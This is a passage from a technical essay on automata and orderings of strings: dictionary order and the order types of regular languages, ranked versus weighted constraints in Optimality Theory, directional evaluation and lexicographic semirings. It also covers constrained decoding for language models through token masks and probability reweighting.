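If the first path reads *au* and the second reads *bv*, then from this state the automaton accepts *bv*, *aubv*, *auaubv* and so on, each earlier in dictionary order than the previous one. Bloom and Zhang prove that the automaton for every language that is not well-ordered has such a state, and that an algorithm can look for one in time proportional to the square of the number of states. In the example, the automaton is in this state when it has read at least three letters and the last one was *b*. Reading *ab* leads back to the state, and reading *b* leads to acceptance.

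### The least string of each length

If a language contains strings of a given length, one of them comes first in dictionary order, because there are only finitely many strings of that length. The set of these first strings, one for each length that occurs in the language, is regular whenever the language is. A string *u* belongs to the set exactly when *u* is in the language and no string of the same length in the language comes before it. "Has the same length" and "comes before" are both synchronous relations, so the closure results for such relations give an automaton for the set.

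We can also build the automaton directly. As it reads *u*, it tracks the state that the original automaton would be in and the set of states that the original could have reached by reading an earlier string of the same length. At the end it accepts *u* if the state is final and the set contains no final state. In the example with no two adjacent *a*'s, the automaton rejects *bab* because the set contains the final state that *aba* leads to. The winners in this language are *aba*, *abab*, *ababa* and so on. In *a*\**b* every string is a winner, because the language has only one string of each length.

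If the original automaton has *n* states, the construction needs at most *n* × 2*ⁿ* states. *The State Complexity of Lexicographically Smallest Words and Computing Successors* (Fleischer and Shallit, 2020) reduces this upper bound to 2 raised to a constant multiple of √(*n* log *n*), and shows that some languages need that many states even if the new automaton can be nondeterministic.

The proof examines how a winning string goes round the loops of the original automaton. If the string goes round two different loops of equal length, we can add a pass round either loop and remove one from the other without changing the string's length. One of these two changes gives an earlier string, unless both changes leave the string as it was. A similar exchange shows that at most one loop has to repeat more than *n* times. A long winning string therefore consists of a beginning, many repetitions of one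 short block, and an end, and the combined length of the beginning and end is limited.

The relevant loops can be chosen so that their lengths add up to at most *n*. The loop that gives the winner may depend on the remainders when the string's length is divided by each loop's length, and the new automaton has to track these remainders. If no two loop lengths share a factor, the number of combinations of remainders is the product of the lengths, which grows as quickly as the length of the shortest string in the example with six divisibility constraints.

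A program that needs only one winner can avoid this large automaton. Dömösi's *Unusual Algorithms for Lexicographical Enumeration* describes algorithms that find the least string of a given length. Mäkinen's *On lexicographic enumeration of regular and context-free languages* (1997) shows how to list the strings of length *n* in dictionary order, in time proportional to *n* per string. Repeating this for each length in turn lists the whole language in length-first order. The same approach cannot work for dictionary order on all lengths at once. A list of *a*\**b* could not begin, because the language has no least string, and a list of all strings would start with ε, *a*, *aa*, *aaa* and never reach *b*.

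### The order types of regular languages

Two ordered sets have the same order type if we can pair up their elements in a way that preserves their order. The strings ε, *a*, *aa* and so on have the order type of the natural numbers, ω. Other regular languages have different order types.

| Language | Its strings in dictionary order | Order type |
|---|---|---|
| *b*\**a* | *a*, *ba*, *bba*, … | The natural numbers (ω) |
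| *a*\**b* | …, *aab*, *ab*, *b* | The negative integers |
| *aa*\**b* \| *bb*\**a* | …, *aab*, *ab*, *ba*, *bba*, … | All the integers |
| *b*\**ab*\**a* | *aa*, *aba*, *abba*, …, then *baa*, *baba*, *babba*, …, and so on | ω copies of ω, one after another (ω²) |
| All strings that end in *b* | Between any two there is another | The rational numbers |

The order on the last language is dense. If *u* comes before *v* and both end in *b*, we can form a string between them by writing *u*, then as many *a*'s as *v* has letters, then a *b*. The new string comes after *u* because it extends *u*. It comes before *v* because either *u* and *v* differ at a position they share, or *v* extends *u* and has a *b* where the new string has an *a*. For example, this construction gives *baab* between *b* and *bb*.

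This language has no first string, since a string of enough *a*'s followed by a *b* comes before any given string in it. It has no last string either, since adding a *b* to any string in it gives a later one. *Isomorphism of regular trees and words* (Lohrey and Mathissen, 2011) uses the same example and cites Cantor's theorem that every countable dense order without a first or last element has the order type of the rational numbers. A ranking of this kind has no best output, and no output has a next-best one after it.

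The set of all strings of *a*'s and *b*'s is not dense in dictionary order, because nothing lies between a string *u* and *ua*. This depends on the rule that a prefix comes before all its extensions. *Structural Infinite-Exponent Partition Relations and Weak Choice Principles* (2026) uses a different rule for binary strings, where a string comes after its extensions that continue with 0 and before those that continue with 1. Under that rule, the set of binary strings has the order type of the rational numbers.

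Every countable order type belongs to some set of strings over two letters, as Bloom and Zhang show by embedding the rational numbers. Regular languages have only some of these types. Lohrey and Mathissen report a result of Heilbrunner's that we can build all the order types of non-empty regular languages from single points with four operations:

- Put one order after another.
- Repeat an order endlessly to the right, as in ω.
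- Repeat an order endlessly to the left, as in the negative integers.
- Shuffle finitely many orders. This replaces each rational number with one of the orders, in such a way that every one of them occurs between any two rational numbers.

Only shuffling produces dense parts. According to *Simple Classes of Automatic Structures* (2025), the first three operations are enough for every regular language whose order contains no copy of the rational numbers.

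Well-ordered regular languages are more limited still. Ésik (2010) notes in *Representing Small Ordinals by Finite Automata* that their order types are exactly those below ω^ω. This is the first order type beyond all of ω, ω², ω³ and so on, where each type in the sequence is ω copies of the one before. He builds an automaton with *n* + 1 states for ω*ⁿ*. The one for ω² accepts *b*\**ab*\**a*, using two loops of *b*'s in sequence.

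The number of loops in the automaton limits the order type. Bloom and Zhang's test implies that, in a well-ordered language over two letters, a run that leaves a loop can never return to it. Each loop can therefore multiply the order type by ω at most once, and a finite automaton has only finitely many loops.

An automaton with a stack can accept a set of strings whose dictionary order has type ω^ω. One such set contains the strings that begin with *n* *b*'s and an *a*, followed by *n* blocks that each consist of any number of *b*'s and then an *a*. The automaton stores the first *n* *b*'s on its stack to check the number of blocks. The strings with *n* = 0 come first, then those with *n* = 1, and so on, so the order type is 1 + ω + ω² + … = ω^ω.

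We may want to know whether the languages of two automata have the same order type, that is, whether one ranking is a relabelling of the other. Lohrey and Mathissen trace the history of this question. Thomas proved that an algorithm can decide it, but his proof gave no practical bound on the running time. Bloom and Ésik then found a polynomial-time algorithm for order types written as expressions in the four operations. An expression can be exponentially longer than the automaton it describes, so their method took exponential time on automata. They asked whether polynomial time was possible for automata too.

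Lohrey and Mathissen showed that it is, for deterministic automata. Their algorithm stores each repeated part of an expression only once and compares the expressions without writing them out in full. For example, an order that doubles 20 times has more than a million points but needs only about 20 short definitions.

The question becomes undecidable if we replace the finite automata with deterministic automata with a stack. It is also undecidable for regular languages if we replace dictionary order with arbitrary synchronous linear orders.

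## Ranked constraints and the position of violations

With ranked constraints, we compare candidates' lists of violation counts in dictionary order, so (1, 3) beats (1, 4), and both beat (2, 0). If we instead compare lists with one count for each place in a text, the preference depends on where the violations are rather than how many there are. In this section, *a* again marks a violation and *b* a clean passage.

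### Why a best list exists

If the number of rules, *p*, is fixed, every non-empty set of candidates has a best list of violation counts, even though some sets of strings have no best string in dictionary order. Each rule in turn keeps the remaining candidates with the fewest violations, and there is always at least one because counts cannot fall below zero. After *p* rules, all the remaining candidates have the same list, and no other candidate has a better one.

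Infinitely many lists are better than (1, 0), since (0, *n*) is better for every *n*. But any series of improvements starting at (1, 0) is finite, because its first step leads to some particular (0, *n*), and at most *n* improvements can follow. This argument would fail if the lists could have any length. The lists (1), (0, 1), (0, 0, 1) and so on improve forever, just as *b*, *ab*, *aab* and so on come ever earlier in dictionary order.

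### Weights in place of priorities

Prince and Smolensky (1997), in *Optimality*, call this arrangement strict domination, because satisfying weaker constraints can never make up for violating a stronger one. Their example is a made-up word, *batak*, with one constraint against syllables that end in a consonant and another against deleting sounds. The word becomes *ba-ta* if the first constraint ranks higher and stays *ba-tak* if the second does. Under the first ranking, a word with fifty syllable-final consonants would lose all fifty.

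A simpler way to combine rules is to give each a weight and add up the weighted violation counts. With three rules and at most 9 violations of each, the weights 100, 10 and 1 reproduce strict priority. Violation counts of (2, 0, 7) give a score of 207, and the first digit where two three-digit scores differ determines which is larger.

Weights of 10 and 1 for two rules stop reproducing strict priority when the lower rule has 10 or more violations. (0, 10) ties with (1, 0), and (0, 11) loses to it, although strict priority prefers both lists that start with 0. Prince (2007), in *Let the decimal system do it for you*, points out that raising the weights only makes the failure occur at a higher count. If the higher rule weighs *r* times as much as the lower one, more than *r* violations of the lower rule outweigh one violation of the higher.

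If no count exceeds *m*, powers of *m* + 1 always work as weights, but they grow quickly. Ten rules with counts of up to 99 need a top weight of 10¹⁸. Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers represent every whole number exactly only up to about 9 × 10¹⁵, so a program that used them could add a violation of the lowest rule, which has weight 1, to a score of 10¹⁸ without changing the score.

Smaller weights are enough if the difficult combinations never occur. *Linguistic Optimization* (Pater, Bhatt and Potts, 2007) gives an example from Lardil, an Australian language, in which the winning pronunciation violates three lower constraints once each and its competitor violates only the top one. Weights of 4, 1, 1 and 1 give the right winner, whose penalty is 3 against the competitor's 4. For words like *batak*, any weights in the right order work, even with no limit on the number of violations,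 because each deletion removes exactly one violation of the other constraint. But if a syllable ends in two consonants, removing one violation takes two deletions. With weights of 1.5 and 1, *ban* then loses its final consonant but *bant* keeps both of its final consonants.

The same applies to an editing program. If each repair removes one privacy violation and adds one clumsy sentence, weighting privacy violations at 2 and clumsy sentences at 1 works as well as strict priority for drafts of any length. But with those weights, the program will leave a violation in place if repairing it adds three clumsy sentences.

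Prince also describes a single score that preserves strict priority without limiting the counts. We write a decimal point and then, for each rule in turn, a 1 for every violation and a single 0 to finish. The list (0, 2) becomes .0110 and (1, 0) becomes .100, so the first list has the lower score. Without the decimal point, the numerals for two rules are the strings of *b*\**ab*\**a* from the previous section, with 1 for *b* and 0 for *a*. Lists of two counts therefore have the order type ω².

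The value of each violation in this score depends on its position in the numeral, so the score is not a weighted sum. The first violation of the top rule adds a tenth, the second a hundredth and the third a thousandth, so violations of the top rule always add up to less than a ninth. The value of a violation of the second rule depends on how many violations of the top rule come before it.

### Choices that only weights can make

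Suppose three replies violate two rules (0, 3), (1, 1) and (3, 0) times. Strict priority chooses the first reply if the first rule ranks higher and the last reply if the second rule does. With equal weights, the middle reply wins because it has 2 violations in total and the others have 3. Prince shows that the middle reply wins whenever the larger weight is less than twice the smaller.

Human languages sometimes let minor violations add up in this way. Pater and colleagues discuss Japanese loanwords, which may contain two voiced consonants of a certain kind, as in *bobu* ("Bob"), or a doubled one, as in *webbu* ("web"). In *doggu* ("dog"), which has both, speakers may replace the doubled consonant with a voiceless one and say *dokku*. If the penalty is 1.5 points for changing a consonant and 1 point for each of the two irregularities, *bobu* and *webbu* stay as they are, but *doggu* changes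 because its penalty is 2 points and that of *dokku* is 1.5. No ranking of the three constraints gives this result, because *doggu* stays if the constraint against changes ranks highest, and *bobu* or *webbu* has to change too if one of the others does.

Weights can also produce arbitrary thresholds. One constraint may favor stress on a heavy syllable (here, one that ends in a consonant), while another adds a violation for each syllable after the stressed one. With weights of 1.5 and 1, a heavy syllable takes the stress if one syllable follows it, but not if two do. Other weights move the limit to five syllables or fifty, and no known language has such limits. Pater and colleagues attribute these limits to the unlimited count rather than the weights, and they prove that weighted constraints with bounded counts allow only finitely many languages. A designer who sets weights for model outputs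 also sets such thresholds, often without knowing where they are.

### Keeping the list

A weighted automaton can use the whole list as a weight instead of reducing it to one number. Roark, Sproat and Shafran (2011), in *Lexicographic Semirings for Exact Automata Encoding of Sequence Models*, put lists on the transitions, as Ellison did. A semiring is a set of weights with two operations, one that combines the weights along a path and one that combines the weights of alternative paths. In a lexicographic semiring, the first operation adds two lists position by position, and the second keeps the better list. Adding the same list to two others never changes which is better, so standard shortest-path algorithms still work.

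*Applications of Lexicographic Semirings to Problems in Speech and Language Processing* (Sproat, Yarmohammadi and colleagues, 2014) uses the plural of *dish* to show how this implements Optimality Theory. The stored form is *dish* + *z*, and the constraints are ranked from highest on the left to lowest on the right. Sibilants are hissing sounds such as *s*, *z* and *sh*.

| Candidate | Adjacent sibilants | Neighbours that differ in voicing | Deletions | Insertions | Changes of voicing |
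|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dishiz* (best) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *dishis* | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| *dish* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *dishs* | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| *dishz* | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Jason Riggle's violation semirings use the same idea. The ranking affects how lists are compared but not how they are added, so one weighted automaton can serve every ranking of the same constraints.

Roark and colleagues used strict priority to make *n*-gram language models back off only when necessary. These older models predict a word from the few words before it, and back off to a shorter sequence when they have no record of the longer one. In an ordinary weighted automaton, a path that backs off unnecessarily may have the lowest weight. Roark and colleagues therefore gave each transition a penalty for backing off as well as the usual weight. A path that backs off less is now preferred regardless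 of its weight, and any positive penalty is enough.

On 888 sets of possible transcriptions from an Arabic speech recognizer, the method always found the same best path as a program with a special "otherwise" transition. An approximation that let the automaton back off freely gave a different best path, or at least a different path weight, in 81% of cases. Enforcing strict priority with the pairs increased the size of the language model only from 97 to 120 megabytes and the running time by only about 11%.

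These methods find the best candidate for one input at a time. No transducer can compare every pair of candidates, even with only two ranked counting rules. The proof resembles the earlier one for "fewer violations of each of two rules". Suppose *a* marks a violation of the higher rule and *c* a violation of the lower one. Let *u* be *aⁿcⁿ* and *v* be *cⁿ⁺¹aⁿ*, with *n* larger than the number of states. Then *u* is better, because both strings have *n* *a*'s and *u* has one fewer *c*.

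If the transducer reads all the *a*'s in *u* before any in *v*, repeating a loop gives *u* more *a*'s than *v*, as before. Otherwise it finishes the *c*'s in *v* first, and a later loop must read at least one *c* from *u*. If that loop reads no *a*'s from *v*, repeating it gives *u* at least as many *c*'s as *v*. If it reads some, leaving the loop out gives *v* fewer *a*'s than *u*. In every case, the transducer accepts a pair in which *u* is not better.

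### Letting the first difference decide

Eisner proposed in 2000 that a constraint should rank the positions in a word, just as Optimality Theory ranks constraints. His directional evaluation aligns two candidates with their common input and scans them from left to right. At the first position where only one candidate has a violation, the other wins. The scan can also run from right to left, depending on the constraint.

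His example has four candidates and a constraint against syllables that end in a consonant. A higher constraint rules out *ban-to-di-bo*, which leaves three.

| Candidate | Violations by syllable | Total |
|---|---|---|
| *ban-ton-di-bo* | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 2 |
| *ban-to-dim-bon* | 1, 0, 1, 1 | 3 |
| *ban-ton-dim-bon* | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 4 |

*ban-ton-di-bo* wins if violations are counted. If the syllables are compared from left to right, all three candidates tie on the first syllable and *ban-to-dim-bon* wins on the second, although it has more violations in total. If they are compared from right to left, *ban-ton-di-bo* wins on the last syllable.

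For a four-syllable word, four ranked yes-or-no constraints, one for each syllable, would give the same result as directional evaluation. But longer words need more constraints, so no fixed list can replace directional evaluation for every input.

Because most phonology is local, most constraints choose the same winner under either method. In every case Eisner knew of where languages have to trade violations in one place against violations in another, they put them as early or as late as higher constraints allow. For example, a language that has to add a vowel to a word of the form CVCCCV (C for a consonant and V for a vowel) may divide it as CVC-CV-CV instead of CV-CVC-CV. Both divisions put the added vowel in the second syllable, but CVC-CV-CV puts it one consonant later.

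### Why alignment prevents endless improvement

Suppose a draft consists of one violating passage, *a*, and an editing program may insert clean passages, each written *b*. If we measured the violation's position in the output, *ba* would be better than *a*, *bba* better than *ba*, and so on forever, because the program could always postpone the violation by inserting another *b*.

Eisner measures positions in the input instead. For an input of *n* symbols, he divides each candidate into *n* + 1 blocks. The first holds whatever the program writes before reading any input, and each of the others holds what it writes between reading one symbol and the next. All the padding in the example goes into the first block, which has no violations, so *a*, *ba* and *bba* all have the list (0, 1) and tie. Every candidate for the same input has a list of *n* + 1 counts, so one of these lists is best, by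 the earlier argument for *p* rules.

### Building the transducer

If GEN is rational, Eisner's construction turns any ranking of directional and capped constraints into a single transducer. This is possible because the transducer only has to track which candidate is ahead, not by how much, since later violations cannot reverse the result.

We start with a transducer for the remaining candidates that has the constraint's violations as weights. Suppose first that each of its transitions reads exactly one input symbol. Each state of the new machine records three things:

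- *q*, the state that the old machine is in on the current path
- *R*, the set of states that it could have reached on the same input with a better list of violations
- *S*, the set of states that it could have reached with a list at least as good

When the new machine follows a transition of weight *w*, the new *R* contains every state that the old machine can reach on the same symbol, either from *R* with any weight or from *S* with a weight below *w*. If the current path leads to a state in the new *R*, a better path leads there too, so we drop the current one. At the end, the new machine accepts if *q* is final and *R* contains no final state.

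Under the rule about consistent spelling, for example, the program must make every word British or every word American, and each change is a violation. The old machine has a starting state and two others, British and American. If the first word is British, the path to British has no violation and the path to American has one. From then on, British is in *R* for the American path, so the new machine rejects that path however many American words follow. The first word therefore determines the spelling of the whole text. A transducer can easily apply this rule, but no transducer can choose the spelling that the majority of words use.

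If the old machine has |*Q*| states, the new one has at most |*Q*| × 3^(|*Q*|−1). There are |*Q*| choices for *q*, and each of the other |*Q*| − 1 states is in *R*, in *S* but not *R*, or in neither. The bound is 27 for the spelling machine, though only five states are reachable. For a machine with 20 states, the bound is about 23 billion. Eisner notes that most of these states are usually unreachable, and that a program can avoid building them by creating states only as it discovers them.

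A generator that inserts material has some transitions that write output without reading input. We first attach that output, and its violations, to the preceding input symbol. If there are several ways to insert material between the same two states, we keep those with the fewest violations.

### More distinctions than a list of counts

Directional evaluation of a single rule ranks all 2ⁿ patterns of violations in a text of *n* passages without ties. A fixed number of counting rules can distinguish far fewer patterns. If each of *s* rules gives fewer than *kn* violations, there are at most (*kn*)*^s* different lists of counts. For a text of 100 passages and ten rules that each apply at most once per passage, there are about 10²⁰ lists of counts but 10³⁰ patterns.

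Eisner uses this to show that ranked counting rules cannot always replace a directional one. For any choice of *s* counting rules, once the texts are long enough, there are two different patterns *x* and *y* of the same length that have identical counts on every rule. Suppose that at the first passage where they differ, *x* is clean and *y* has a violation. Now take a draft that matches *x* except that this passage is undecided. The editing program may fill the gap with a clean passage and leave the rest alone, or fill it with a violation and rewrite everything after it, so both *x* and *y* are candidates. The directional rule chooses only *x*, but the counting rules either choose both or reject both.

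### Which rules should have strict priority

Developers face the same choice between weights and priorities when they train language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, describes several ways to combine scores for helpfulness and safety. In a weighted sum, helpfulness can outweigh safety. Developers can instead maximize helpfulness among replies whose safety score is above a threshold, or train for safety first and helpfulness afterwards.

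Strict priority makes most sense for a rule whose violations are serious and easy to avoid. Better prose does not compensate for revealing a password, but with fixed weights, a reply that reveals one would be preferred if the competing reply had enough small faults. A ranking is also easier to inspect, because the highest-ranked rule on which two replies differ explains the result.

Under strict priority, the smallest difference on the top rule overrides all the rules below it. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) describes such an objective as one that prefers an infinitesimal gain on the first priority to a large gain on the second, and suggests that one might be needed for a critical safety requirement. Whether this is reasonable depends on how finely the top rule grades the replies. Violation counts often tie, which lets the lower rules decide, but a neural classifier's scores rarely tie. If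 a classifier gives two replies harm scores of 0.0213 and 0.0214, strict priority chooses the first reply even if that reply is useless and the difference is noise.

In an example from *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026), a model trained with a weight of 0.8 on harmlessness flatly refused a request for sexually explicit writing. With equal weights on harmlessness and helpfulness, the model still declined to write anything explicit but offered a romantic scene instead. Both replies would satisfy a yes-or-no rule against explicit content, and the second could then rank higher because it is more helpful. If a finer harmlessness score took strict priority over helpfulness, the refusal might rank higher because it is very slightly safer.

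Treating small differences as ties can create cycles. Suppose replies *x*, *y* and *z* have harm scores of 1, 2 and 3 and contain 3, 2 and 1 clumsy sentences, and we ignore differences in harm of up to 1. Then *y* beats *x* and *z* beats *y* on style, but *x* beats *z* on harm, so no reply is best. Sorting the scores into fixed grades avoids cycles, but two nearly equal scores may then get different grades.

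Strict priority is also harder to achieve in training than in choosing between finished replies. A program that compares twenty finished replies can compare their lists of violations directly. *SPA* (2025) treats putting harmlessness before helpfulness as a lexicographic problem, but describes fully optimizing harmlessness before starting on helpfulness as infeasible. It instead approximates the priority by fine-tuning the model on pairs of better and worse replies. *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026), which also puts a primary objective ahead of auxiliary ones, urges developers to check that their hierarchy reflects what they intend.

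When several faults matter about equally, compromise is often better. *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) treats safety and helpfulness as separate criteria and looks for Pareto-efficient trade-offs, in which neither can improve without making the other worse. The replies with counts (0, 3), (1, 1) and (3, 0) are all efficient. If the rules concern tone and formatting, most people would probably choose (1, 1), which no ranking of the rules can select.

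### When early violations matter more

Directional evaluation suits outputs in which an early mistake spoils what follows. In a calculation with a fixed series of steps, a mistake in the second step may make the remaining steps useless even if each follows correctly from the one before. The position of the first mistake is then a better guide to the answer's quality than the total number of mistakes. Directional evaluation also suits forms whose most important fields come first.

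It may also suit a filter that stops displaying a reply at its first violation, since the user sees the most text when that violation comes latest. But independently written replies share no input that would fix the positions. If we number the passages in each reply instead, harmless filler at the start can improve a reply's rank, as in the example of endless padding.

Directional evaluation is usually wrong for unrequested personal details, because a detail does about as much harm at the end of an answer as at the beginning. Evaluation from left to right prefers *baaaaaaaaa*, with nine violations, to *abbbbbbbbb*, with one, because its first violation comes later. Evaluation from right to left gives too much weight to the end of the answer instead.

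A designer who needs a transducer can reduce this problem by ranking a capped count above the directional rule. With a cap of 3, a draft with one violation beats a draft with nine wherever the violations occur, and position decides only between drafts with the same capped count. A draft with three violations still loses to one with forty if the first of the forty comes later. The cap therefore has to be high enough for the drafts the program will receive.

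## Automata that steer generation token by token

The methods for ranked and directional rules choose among finished candidates. An automaton can also act while the model is still writing, by limiting which tokens may come next. Engineers call this constrained decoding.

### From a pattern to a token mask

A designer writes a pattern in characters, but the model writes tokens, and the two often don't line up. In an example from Koo and colleagues, a model that writes the function call *foo(x="bar")* may produce *x="* as a single token, which covers a variable name, an equals sign and the start of a quotation. Their method therefore translates the pattern into tokens before generation begins:

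1. Compile the regular expression into an automaton over characters.
2. Build a transducer that spells out tokens. It has one resting state and a loop for every token, which reads the token and writes its characters one at a time.
3. Feed the output of the transducer into the automaton, combine the two into one machine, and make it deterministic. The result reads tokens instead of characters.
4. During generation, use this machine to set the token mask at each step.

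Suppose the pattern is one or more copies of *foo* followed by *d*, and the only tokens are *f*, *oo*, *foo*, *for* and *food*. At the start, the mask allows *f*, *foo* and *food*. After *f* it allows only *oo*. Since no token consists of *d* alone, every accepted sequence ends with *food*. The text *foofood* can be tokenized in two ways, as *foo* + *food* or as *f* + *oo* + *food*.

Vocabularies can have more than 100,000 tokens, so a state that allows any next character would need a transition for nearly every token. Koo and colleagues replace these transitions with a single one that has a precomputed mask. They report that their system compiles patterns about 7,000 times faster than Willard and Louf's earlier method.

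The machine in step 3 accepts every spelling of a permitted text, but a model is normally trained only on the spelling that its tokenizer produces. In *Tokenization as Finite-State Transduction*, Cognetta and Okazaki (2025) give the example of *abaabcc*, which can be spelled in eight ways with the tokens *a*, *b*, *c*, *ab*, *bc* and *abc*. A tokenizer that always takes the longest matching token produces only *ab* + *a* + *abc* + *c*. They build a transducer for this kind of tokenizer and another for byte-pair encoding, which the GPT, Llama and Qwen models use. The second is surprising, because byte-pair encoding merges neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority instead of working from left to right. Combining the pattern with the transducer for a model's tokenizer gives a mask that allows only the spelling that the tokenizer produces.

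Such details are easy to get wrong. *Pitfalls, Subtleties, and Techniques in Automata-Based Subword-Level Constrained Generation* reports subtle errors, some in existing libraries, that can affect how well a constrained model performs.

The table shows what several current systems accept. The library entries come from *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026), and the entries for commercial services come from tests in *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026).

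| System | Constraints it accepts |
|---|---|
| Outlines | Regular expressions, which it turns into finite automata |
| XGrammar, Guidance | Context-free grammars, which need a stack |
| OpenAI's interface | JSON schemas and grammars for other formats |
| Anthropic's and xAI's interfaces | JSON schemas only |

JSON is a common format for structured data, and a JSON schema lists the fields that an output must have and the type of each. An automaton can enforce many schemas, including most of those for function calls, which a model outputs to make a program do something such as look up the weather.

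### Dead ends

A mask makes sure that an acceptable ending always exists, but reaching it may take more tokens than the system's limit. If a pattern allows a quotation of any length, the model may still be inside it when it reaches the limit. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, tested masks on function calls of up to 128 tokens, and about 5% of the JSON outputs did not satisfy the schema.

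They prevent this by working backwards from the final states. For each state and number of remaining tokens, their program computes whether the automaton can still reach a final state. The mask then removes every token that would make this impossible. All outputs satisfied the schema, and generation took 1.10 times as long as without a constraint, compared with 1.08 times for an ordinary mask.

Masks can also conflict with other settings. Many decoders consider only the most likely tokens at each step, and the mask may forbid all of them. In *A Formal Approach for Understanding the Behavior of Constrained Language Models*, Iturbide, Yovine and Carrasco (2026) had the early model GPT-2 write a number of the form 0.5 or 0.27 while choosing among its 200 most likely tokens. If the first digit after the point was between 1 and 5, the model could finish. After any other digit, none of the 200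 tokens was allowed, and this happened with a probability of about 43%. Their remedy is to go back one token, forbid the choice that led to the dead end, and record this for later runs.

### How a mask distorts probabilities

Suppose a form field for whether children may use a certain tool accepts only *Yes, always* or *No*. The model starts its answer with *Yes* 90% of the time and with *No* 10% of the time. After *Yes*, it nearly always adds a condition, such as *but only with an adult*, and continues with *always* only 1% of the time. After *No*, it always stops.

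| First token | Probability | Chance of a valid completion | Product | Share with a mask | Correct share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Yes* | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 90% | 8.3% |
| *No* | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10% | 91.7% |

Both first tokens have a valid completion, so the mask allows both and leaves their probabilities unchanged. If the model picks *Yes*, the mask forces it to add *always*. The system answers *Yes, always* 90% of the time, although the model alone would give this answer less than 1% of the time.

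To get the correct shares, we could let the model write freely and discard every answer that the form does not accept. Of 1,000 answers, about 9 would be *Yes, always* and 100 would be *No*, so *Yes, always* would make up 9 of the 109 valid answers. This procedure is called rejection sampling, and here it takes about nine attempts per valid answer. It quickly becomes impractical as outputs get longer. If an output has to pass 20 points at which the model stays within the pattern half the time, only about one attempt in a million succeeds.

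In general, the correct probability of a token is proportional to the model's own probability for it times the chance that the model would then complete the text validly. A mask replaces this chance with 1 whenever it is above zero.

Correct conditioning does not always give the designer a better answer. Without the constraint, the model would most likely give a qualified yes, but the corrected system usually answers *No*. The form cannot express the qualification, so the designer should change the pattern.

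### Reweighting by the number of violations

A mask can enforce a limit, such as at most two personal details in an answer, but it has no effect on the choice between an answer with two details and one with none. To express a graded preference, we can multiply the probability of each complete output *x* by a penalty that depends on its violation count *v*(*x*):

new probability of *x* ∝ *p*(*x*) × *e*^(−*λv*(*x*))

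Here *p*(*x*) is the model's probability for *x*, ∝ means "proportional to", and *λ* sets the strength of the preference. If *λ* is 0, nothing changes, and if *λ* is about 0.69, each violation halves an output's weight. As *λ* grows, nearly all the probability goes to the outputs with the fewest violations among those the model can produce. For ordinary values of *λ*, an irrelevant sentence about the weather no longer wins merely by breaking no rule, because the model gives it a very low probability as a reply to most questions. Several rules can each have their own *λ*, but this combines them in a weighted sum rather than in strict order of priority.

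A one-state weighted automaton can count violations as the model writes. One method multiplies the probability of each token that adds a violation by *e*^(−*λ*), rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and picks a token. Like masking, this wrongly ignores how likely each token is to lead to later violations.

Suppose the model is equally likely to open an answer in two ways, and each personal detail halves the answer's weight. Opening A contains no personal details but leads to an anecdote with four. Opening B contains one, and no others follow. The obvious method, which counts only the details generated so far, halves B's weight immediately and leaves A's unchanged, so it picks A two times in three. Over the complete answers, A has a weight of 0.5 × 1/16 and B has a weight of 0.5 × 1/2, so the correct probability of A is one in nine.

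The correct probability of a next token *t* is proportional to a product of three factors:

*p*(*t*) × *e*^(−*λd*(*t*)) × *F*(*t*)

The first is the model's probability for *t* after the text so far. The second is the penalty for the *d*(*t*) violations that *t* adds. *F*(*t*) is the average penalty factor for the text after *t*, over all the ways the model might continue. For a hard constraint, *F*(*t*) is the chance of a valid completion.

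The automaton alone does not determine *F*(*t*). It is in the same state after *Here is what my neighbour told me* as after *Here is how to boil an egg*, because neither contains a violation, but the model is much more likely to reveal personal details after the first. The expected number of later violations does not determine *F*(*t*) either. If each violation halves the weight, and a continuation has no violations half the time and ten the other half, the average penalty factor is about 0.5, but applying the penalty to the average of five violations gives 1/32.

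### Estimating what comes later

Grammar-aligned decoding, which Park and colleagues proposed in 2024, aims to give each output that meets a hard constraint the probability it would have if we sampled from the model and discarded all invalid outputs. According to Lee and colleagues, sampling with exactly these probabilities is intractable, so practical methods approximate them. One such method, adaptive sampling, records how much probability the constraint has blocked after each prefix and uses this to correct later attempts. In the form example, a single attempt that starts with *Yes* is enough to show that the mask blocks 99% of the continuations.

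Another approach replaces the language model with a hidden Markov model, which is simple enough that we can compute the exact chance of a valid completion. The model has a finite number of hidden states. At each step it produces a token and then moves to a next state, both with probabilities that depend only on its current state. We can run it alongside the constraint's automaton and compute the chance of a valid completion for each pair of states, one from each machine, and each number of remaining tokens. The calculation works backwards from the final states, like the check for dead ends, but adds up probabilities instead of recording only whether a completion exists.

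Dang and colleagues trace this idea to GeLaTo (2023), which could make a model include given keywords. Its successor, Ctrl-G (2024), accepts any deterministic automaton. If a sentence has to contain *car*, *snow* and *drive*, an ordinary mask only stops the model from ending the sentence too early, since the missing words can always come later. A hidden Markov model can help by raising the probability of tokens likely to lead to those words.

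Dang and colleagues extended the approach to nondeterministic automata, which can be far smaller than deterministic ones. For SQL, their nondeterministic automaton over characters has 7,999 states and the deterministic one has 57,263. Over tokens, the nondeterministic automaton has 31,858 states, and their computer ran out of memory while building the deterministic one. But an output counts once for every path that accepts it, so outputs with several paths get too much weight, and a later step has to correct this.

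The hidden Markov model is trained on two million samples from the language model, which take about two hours to draw on one GPU. Training takes up to three more GPU-hours. Both steps are needed only once per language model, but generation also takes 3.11 times as long as without a constraint with 1,024 hidden states, and 10.2 times as long with 16,384.

Dang and colleagues use the method only for hard constraints, but the same backward calculation can handle violation counts from a deterministic counter. It multiplies by *e*^(−*λ*) at each violation and gives *F*(*t*) for the hidden Markov model. How well this works for the language model would depend on how closely the hidden Markov model predicts the language model's violations. A hidden Markov model with a few thousand hidden states may learn which words tend to follow each other, but is less likely to predict that a story is about to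 identify somebody.

### Many drafts at once

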